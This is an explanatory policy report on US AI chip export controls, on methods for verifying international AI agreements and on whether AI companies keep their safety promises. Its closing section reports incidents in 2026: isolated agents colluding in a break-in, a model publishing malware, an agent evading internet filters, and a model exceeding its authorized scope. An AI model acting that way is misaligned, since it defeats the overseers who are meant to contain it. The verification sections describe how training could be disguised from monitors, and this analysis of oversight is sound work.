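The gap in installed chips is smaller than the gap in output. In early 2025, Epoch researchers found that about 75% of the computing power of known large AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. That count is old and incomplete. The researchers also classified clusters by location, so a data center in Malaysia counted as Malaysian even if its customers were Chinese.

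### Four years of controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Whether a chip was covered depended partly on how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

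BIS dropped that test in October 2023. The rules now cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400.

| Date | American step | What followed |
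|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sells China chips with slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits based on TPP; Chinese companies covered wherever they buy | Nvidia designs the H20; Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia |
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chipmaking equipment and fast memory | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
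| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences worldwide for chips and some model weights | The Trump administration declines to enforce it |
| April to August 2025 | H20 sales stopped, then allowed for a 15% share of the revenue | Beijing discourages purchases |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales | Beijing holds back most of the chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting out chips abroad and for sales to five more countries | Beijing threatens countermeasures |

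In December 2025, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200 to China. This was a large concession because the H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on these shipments. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200 chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and they incurred a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

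China bought few of them. By August, Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China but still forecast no data-center revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). Licensed sales of the H200 and related chips reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips.

Reuters also reported that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. They would have cost about $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as revenue, or Reuters' figure is too high. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it no longer shipped these chips to China, but gave no reason.

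### Renting chips through foreign data centers

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centers in the region sold computing time to Chinese customers. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

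BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers Macau and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes.

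Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832, the H100's exact TPP, gives a limit of about 758 H100s. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform:

758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a tenth of the computation estimated to have trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and less than DeepSeek-V3 took. A company is unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch with so little, but it could still improve an existing model or serve customers. The rule limits computing power rather than total operations, so a company that rented up to the limit for a year could perform nearly half as many operations as GPT-4's training is estimated to have taken.

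According to Financial Express, several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200 chips under licence, thirteen times as many as each can now rent from one foreign data center without a licence.

Sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data center refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Data centers count as one only if they share work across a network, so a Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centers, though it would struggle to use them all together for a single training run.

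The rule has two larger gaps. First, it exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports them, and an inspector may struggle to confirm what rented chips are computing. Second, it doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could in principle rent far more computing power in Texas than in Malaysia, although American officials could inspect the Texas data centers more easily.

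Data centers already renting out this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule came out, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Five more countries, and a doubt about the law

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however the chips will be used. BIS thinks buyers in these countries are more likely to pass chips on to China. American-owned recipients are exempt if their suppliers report each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with an exception for certain approved companies.

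About 40 countries already faced such requirements, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the change is smaller than it sounds. But a Singaporean company now needs a licence for chips that an American company can install next door without that licence, even though Singapore belongs to Washington's Pax Silica coalition.

BIS could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade those countries' export status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had already announced that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

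It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside export law, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency this power. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says the bill passed the House, but it hasn't become law. A company that sued could argue that BIS wouldn't have asked for a power it already had.

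BIS seems to have a stronger legal case when it regulates new chip sales, because chips are plainly exports. Its demand that existing data centers get a licence is weaker, and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. But BIS warns centers that don't comply of future export restrictions, and a data center that can't buy new chips will soon lose its customers, however a court eventually rules.

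BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. In its view, a chip sent to a data center in Malaysia is exported "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of the data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deals "contestable". Such claims could expose companies to penalties for deals their lawyers had reasonably thought were allowed.

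### Smuggling and the Megaspeed inquiry

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be about a million chips, far more than Nvidia's licensed sales in 2026. If they were all H100s, they would have four times the computing power of the 300,000 Huawei chips.

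This is one firm's estimate, and the US government hasn't confirmed it. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that in late November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was still promising tighter controls if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

Criminal cases give a firmer minimum for chip smuggling. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, says prosecutors under Trump have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. At $30,000 per chip, each billion dollars represents about 33,000 chips. The total must be higher, because these cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found.

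Enforcement can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with the Singaporean police. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, an October 2025 investigation claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted it to ship to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

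The trade truce may also have slowed enforcement, weakening the controls without any change to the rules. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News.

### Keeping models out of China

A Chinese laboratory that can learn from an American model needs fewer chips to come close to matching it. In February 2026, months before the American security agencies made their accusation, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer might also produce, so a company would have to look for patterns across many accounts to detect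 distillation.

Beijing's reply that distillation is normal business has some basis, because developers everywhere distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its rules, through accounts that hide who is using them. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders can't easily check. It is also hard to tell how much distillation contributes to China's progress. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would roughly double if China couldn't follow American laboratories, but following them also includes learning from published research and gossip.

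The June order that cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a much blunter way to limit access. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so such an order can cover a company's own foreign staff. Anthropic already barred customers in China, so most of the people it newly excluded came from countries that weren't rivals.

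The United States has no general rule on exporting model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but the administration never enforced it. A November rule formally removed that requirement, according to the National Law Review (2026). American policy on models therefore relies mostly on the companies' own security and any emergency orders the government issues.

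### How Beijing answers

The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

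China's strongest countermeasure is its control over critical minerals. It processes most of the world's rare earths, which go into motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment, and produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in radar. In October 2025 it announced broad licence requirements for goods containing Chinese rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce. China suspended those requirements for a year, and in return the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

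That success makes the threat credible. But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks bringing back the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She expects Beijing to try to influence the friendlier members of Trump's team instead. China had also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026.

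Domestic chips are China's longer-term answer, which helps to explain why Beijing held back the H200s, since Huawei loses orders when Alibaba buys from Nvidia. Chinese commentators disagree about how much this substitution can achieve. Experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* claim that American restrictions won't curb the country's AI development. Two weeks later, analysts quoted by Tao in the same newspaper conceded that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing power. They expected cheap AI services to do well on Chinese chips, but training frontier models to be harder.

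SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese laboratories could also reserve their scarce chips in China for training models and use data centers abroad to run them for customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

### Time, leverage and mistrust

Chip controls could delay a rival by limiting its compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute would need roughly a year and a half to match the leader's current model. Halving that country's compute would add another seven or eight months.

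The measured gap is shorter than a year and a half, presumably because China can copy American work, smuggle or rent chips, and use them efficiently. Each weakens the controls, though the November rule addresses renting. CNBC reported Tao's view that tighter access to chips and limits on distillation could together widen the gap through 2027.

Chinese models are still only months behind after four years of controls, but if SemiAnalysis is right about smuggling, China has never faced a tight embargo, so its progress can't show what one would do. There is better evidence that shortages matter. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, has called the chip embargo his company's main problem, and Chinese companies have rented data centers abroad. Chips that no longer go to data centers serving China also go to other buyers instead. The investment bank Jefferies expected the new rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion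 to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year. Nvidia said it had enough other orders to make up for this, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If many of those buyers are American, the rule will widen the gap by giving American companies more chips as well as leaving Chinese companies with fewer.

The opposing claim, that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, is also partly right. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, but companies like Alibaba preferred Nvidia's chips and gave Chinese suppliers little business. The embargo gave those suppliers customers. The H200 episode suggests that this can't easily be undone. When Washington offered better chips, Beijing rejected most of them, which weakens Nvidia's argument that sales keep China dependent. It also means that lifting the controls now would do less to slow Chinese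 chipmaking than it might have in 2022.

Chinese self-reliance in chips would make the controls useless, and how soon that happens depends mainly on chipmaking equipment and memory, where China is still far behind. If China needs ten years to become self-reliant and the most dangerous AI arrives in three, the controls will have served their purpose. If AI develops more slowly, the United States may have helped to create a competitor that it can no longer restrain.

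The controls have brought less bargaining power than their supporters hoped. Washington has traded chip access for calm in the trade war, but no known deal has exchanged chips for a Chinese commitment on AI safety. Bessent's new rule came days before the Shenzhen summit. Neither Trump's opening remarks there nor the Chinese account mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That week Trump told Fox News that the United States could sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That prospect gives Beijing a reason to wait instead of making concessions.

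The controls also deepen mistrust, though not enough so far to end the talks. Xi welcomed Trump warmly two days after BIS released the rule. The mistrust may become a problem when negotiators turn to limits on AI itself. Beijing would have to believe that a cap on computing power was meant to prevent a disaster, even though Washington has limited China's computing power for four years to stay ahead.

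## Could anyone check that an agreement is kept?

If Washington and Beijing agreed to cap computing power, each would want evidence that the other was complying. The checks wouldn't have to catch every violation. In the worked example with a 10% chance of disaster, a penalty above 4.5 made restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, a penalty above 9 would have the same effect.

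Inspectors would need to know where the large clusters of AI chips are, what those chips are running, and whether a model passed its tests before anyone used it. Much of the research on this goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. Developers would keep records showing how training had produced that model, and governments would watch the chip supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

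*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND survey, describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent methods each caught 60% of violations, together they would catch about 94%. But a country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point, so it will build a hidden data center if inspectors would catch 99% of violations at known ones and only 20% at hidden ones.

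### Two treaties, with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, Moscow had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and some leading Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

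Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991 and kept a continuous watch at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed some of what came out. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, the United States kept much of its evidence secret, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

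Like missiles, advanced AI chips come from a few factories, and inspectors can count them. But counting chips would not be enough to show that an agreement is being kept, because the same cluster can serve customers or train a forbidden model, much as a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons.

### Finding the chips

Small data centers are harder to find by their heat than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, but the chillers on a site a tenth that size resemble those of a hotel or hospital. The limit comes from a single analysis, in which image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect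 smaller sites.

Satellite images are available now, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that they can distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. Electricity records have a similar weakness, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. A government could also disguise a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding 100,000 H100 chips underwater would be possible but very demanding, and that it would be easier to hide them in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

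Counting chips as they leave the factory would avoid much of this search. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new chip there and track it to a data center. No international registry exists, and a new one would miss chips that companies had already bought. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips each.

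A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Tampering could defeat this check, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent it. Still, Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the authorities would be alerted if many chips stopped answering.

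### Finding out what the chips are running

During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of data and adjust the model's weights, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to their software.

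Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work only, then had a monitor flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But this was a laboratory test on one chip with a small model. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals somehow.

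The method also depends on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of these recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

A power meter for a whole building would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a building's power use can reveal AI training. The method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training from most five-minute checks, but a full day of monitoring still exposed at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

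Power readings can show that training is under way, but not whether the model is a permitted one. To check that, inspectors could have the developer save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code. They would then pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation and see whether they arrived at the next set of weights. If a developer had faked 50 out of 1,000 intervals, inspectors who repeated 60 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake.

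The same computation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors would have to accept near matches, which leaves some room for forgery. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version of the method for customers checking what an AI provider did for them, but a hostile government would be much harder to guard against. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the method as still needing research.

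Records also can't reveal a training run that the developer left out. To find one, inspectors would have to compare the records with the power readings. If a cluster was busy for 90 days and the records cover only 70, the operator would have to explain the other 20.

Network taps would provide another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would be attached to every cable between a data center and the outside world. It would turn the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the underlying data. Inspectors would store the hashes and later ask the operator to produce the data behind a random sample of them inside a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

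The device could stop a secretly trained model from leaving the building through those cables, but it couldn't stop the training. It would also be useless if the site had a connection inspectors didn't know about. Nobody has built one yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps between the chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware.

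Chips could also sign a record of everything they ran. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. If inspectors found a flaw that software couldn't fix, the owners might have to replace the hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Was the model tested?

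To enforce a rule that developers must test models before using them, inspectors would need to test the real model and then confirm that the company is using that one. They could take a hash of the weights during testing and compare it with a hash of the model in use, or rerun a sample of the model's answers to see whether they match. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot relied on security features built into chips, and those features might not withstand an attack by a hostile government.

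A model that a company uses only for its own research is harder to check, because outsiders have no product to examine. Even a perfect check would establish only that a model got a certain score, which may not mean the model is safe.

### Inspectors, insiders and spies

Inspectors inside a data center could count the chips, look for hidden rooms and install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work at nuclear sites. But inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, and they can only visit places they know about or suspect. These methods exist today, but American and Chinese inspectors have no right to enter each other's AI data centers.

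Large projects also involve many people who might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. AI that automates research would make such small teams more practical.

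Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, protection for anonymous reports, and rewards for reporting violations. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies, with questions limited to an agreed list to protect trade secrets. Governments could set up such programmes quickly because they need little new technology. It is much less certain how well they would work in an authoritarian state, since Pasechnik revealed what he knew only after he had left the Soviet Union.

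National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission by combining satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But they can miss a well-guarded project, and a government that reveals its evidence may also reveal its source, which was a problem in the INF dispute. If other countries had to take an accusation on trust, they would find it hard to agree on penalties.

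### The price of openness

In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would put biodefense work and trade secrets at risk without catching determined cheats. AI companies and armies have similar fears. A list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, especially if governments were threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and an inspector could steal a model by copying its weights.

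The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal system as one that proves a country is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. One way to get closer to this is a jointly guarded computing facility. The inspecting country would supply and run the computers, while the inspected country would guard the building and allow only a small amount of information to leave, with no limit on what could enter. That limit could let inspection results out without letting a model's weights leak, since ten thousand pass-or-fail results take up 1.25 kilobytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model might take up 2 terabytes, more than a billion times as much.

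This would protect the weights better than the algorithms, since a valuable training method might fit into a few lines. Showing a developer the tests in advance would also let it prepare for them, but if they are kept secret, the developer can't be sure what they are designed to extract. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some tests and keeping others secret.

The monitoring equipment could contain tools for spying or sabotage. To reduce this risk, both countries could use the same simple designs and take apart a random sample of the equipment. Cankaya and colleagues also propose splitting the light in the fiber that carries the hashes, so that the operator could see everything inspectors received.

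Military sites are even harder to check, because governments guard them most closely and a cheating country could hide a cluster there. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) found workable approaches to verifying some agreements, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. But they expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. The rule on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen would need checks on military sites or devices.

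### Smaller clusters and better algorithms

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that limits on training compute are effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models below the limit aren't dangerous. Both may stop being true.

Rahman's simulations suggest that developers could exceed existing and proposed training limits by spreading the work over clusters too small for any proposed monitoring rule to cover, though at a higher cost. The estimates for the largest runs are uncertain because those runs go far beyond what anyone has publicly tried. Rahman thinks that a chip registry, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence could together make such projects detectable again. A registry would help most, because spreading the work out requires more chips in total. Monitoring internet traffic would probably help little.

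Better algorithms weaken a limit on training compute even if everyone obeys it. Suppose an agreement caps each training run at 10²⁴ operations, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After two years, a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run with nine times as many operations does today, and after four years, 81 times as many. To keep capability fixed, governments would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its original level after two years.

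Secret sites could get smaller at the same rate, so a project that needs 90,000 H100s today would shrink to the limit of reliable satellite detection in two years. According to Rahman, a dollar also buys 1.37 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. Together, the two trends would let a secret project with a fixed budget do about 17 times as much effective training after two years.

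Inspectors would struggle to enforce the research ban in MIRI's treaty, and even with the ban, these efficiency gains might not stop. After consulting the drafters, Rahman assumed that efficiency would still grow by 50% a year, so a fixed cap would allow 2.25 times as much effective training after two years, instead of nine times as much. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given level of capability indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to understand new capabilities and build defenses before those capabilities spread.

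### What rivals could check now

Promises to stop an activity entirely are often the easiest to check. Inspectors with access to a data center can confirm that it is switched off even if they know nothing about algorithms. It is much harder to confirm that a working data center is training only small models.

| Promise | Could a rival check it at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|
| Switch off declared data centers | Yes, with inspectors and power meters on site |
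| Build no more very large data centers | Mostly, by satellite, unless someone disguises them |
| Declare every large cluster | Partly, because about a million chips may have no known owner |
| Train nothing above a limit at declared sites | Not reliably; sensors have worked in the laboratory, but rechecking training records still needs research |
| Test models before public release | With a cooperative company, yes; between hostile governments, not yet |
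| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Only through insiders, such as embedded evaluators or whistleblowers |
| Stop research into better algorithms | No, apart from what interviews and spies might reveal |
| Keep humans in charge of military AI | No |

Sensors, taps and secure testing facilities could change some of these answers, but they have received little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of device, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for verification and related chip technology. They recommend starting with pilot projects, then having expert hackers try to defeat the equipment before anyone mass-produces it. Closely monitoring every AI chip could take millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

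## Do AI companies hold back when it costs them?

Governments would need fewer inspectors if AI companies reliably kept their promises even when doing so hurt them. The companies have made safety promises since 2023, but most were easy to keep at the time. In 2026 safety began to interfere with training and sales, so how the companies acted that year is better evidence of whether they will keep such promises than anything they had signed.

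### Promises made in advance

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the five leading American laboratories and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris, and it published the final version after six months instead of the three it had promised.

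In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies had promised to pause development but had not specified what capability would make them do it.

Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House from 2023, using a scoring guide for each commitment. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also get zero, so the scores partly measure openness. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company would delay a profitable model, since publishing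 a report or hiring a testing team is fairly cheap.

Some safety frameworks let a company relax its commitments if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's, as revised in April 2025, lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision. These provisions are reasonable in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to hold back as long as the others do, but they allow the least careful company to release all the others from their promises.

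Companies also rewrite their promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of measures in place. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic's policy still lacked the detailed warning tests for the fourth level that it had originally promised. Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

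Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had already defended this approach. He compares early commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company improves after release, because a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon afterwards. His argument fairly answers the complaint that the promises are vague. It is less convincing when a company revises a promise just as it starts to limit what the company can do, because outsiders then can't tell whether the company has learned something or is backing out.

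In February 2026 Anthropic removed the central promise of its policy, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Aschenbrenner takes the same view of countries, that only a leader with time to spare can be careful. The top American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so perhaps none of them will ever feel it has enough time to be careful.

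### What stopped in 2026

Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI had halted some of their work anyway. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to a report METR published in August. In the cases Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, one of its models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

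The table includes the main cases in 2026 in which a company stopped or withheld something. Several involve reinforcement learning, the part of training that teaches a model to act as an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped or withheld | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
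| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders, and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not stated |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it trusts its new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
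| November | Anthropic | Start of pre-training for its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | Until they meet its standards |

OpenAI's broad September pause followed an incident on the 20th, according to Press Trust of India. An agent in a training run got past the filters meant to keep it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI gave no date for resuming.

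Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This was probably the most expensive decision in the table, since OpenAI had already built the model and could have started selling it within weeks. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product and a legal liability, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

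In October, Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos had also probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post that Tech Trenches quotes. While the model was held back, a trusted group of partners used it to strengthen their defenses, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Amodei's estimate is hard to check because nobody outside the company knows how far ahead Mythos was in February.

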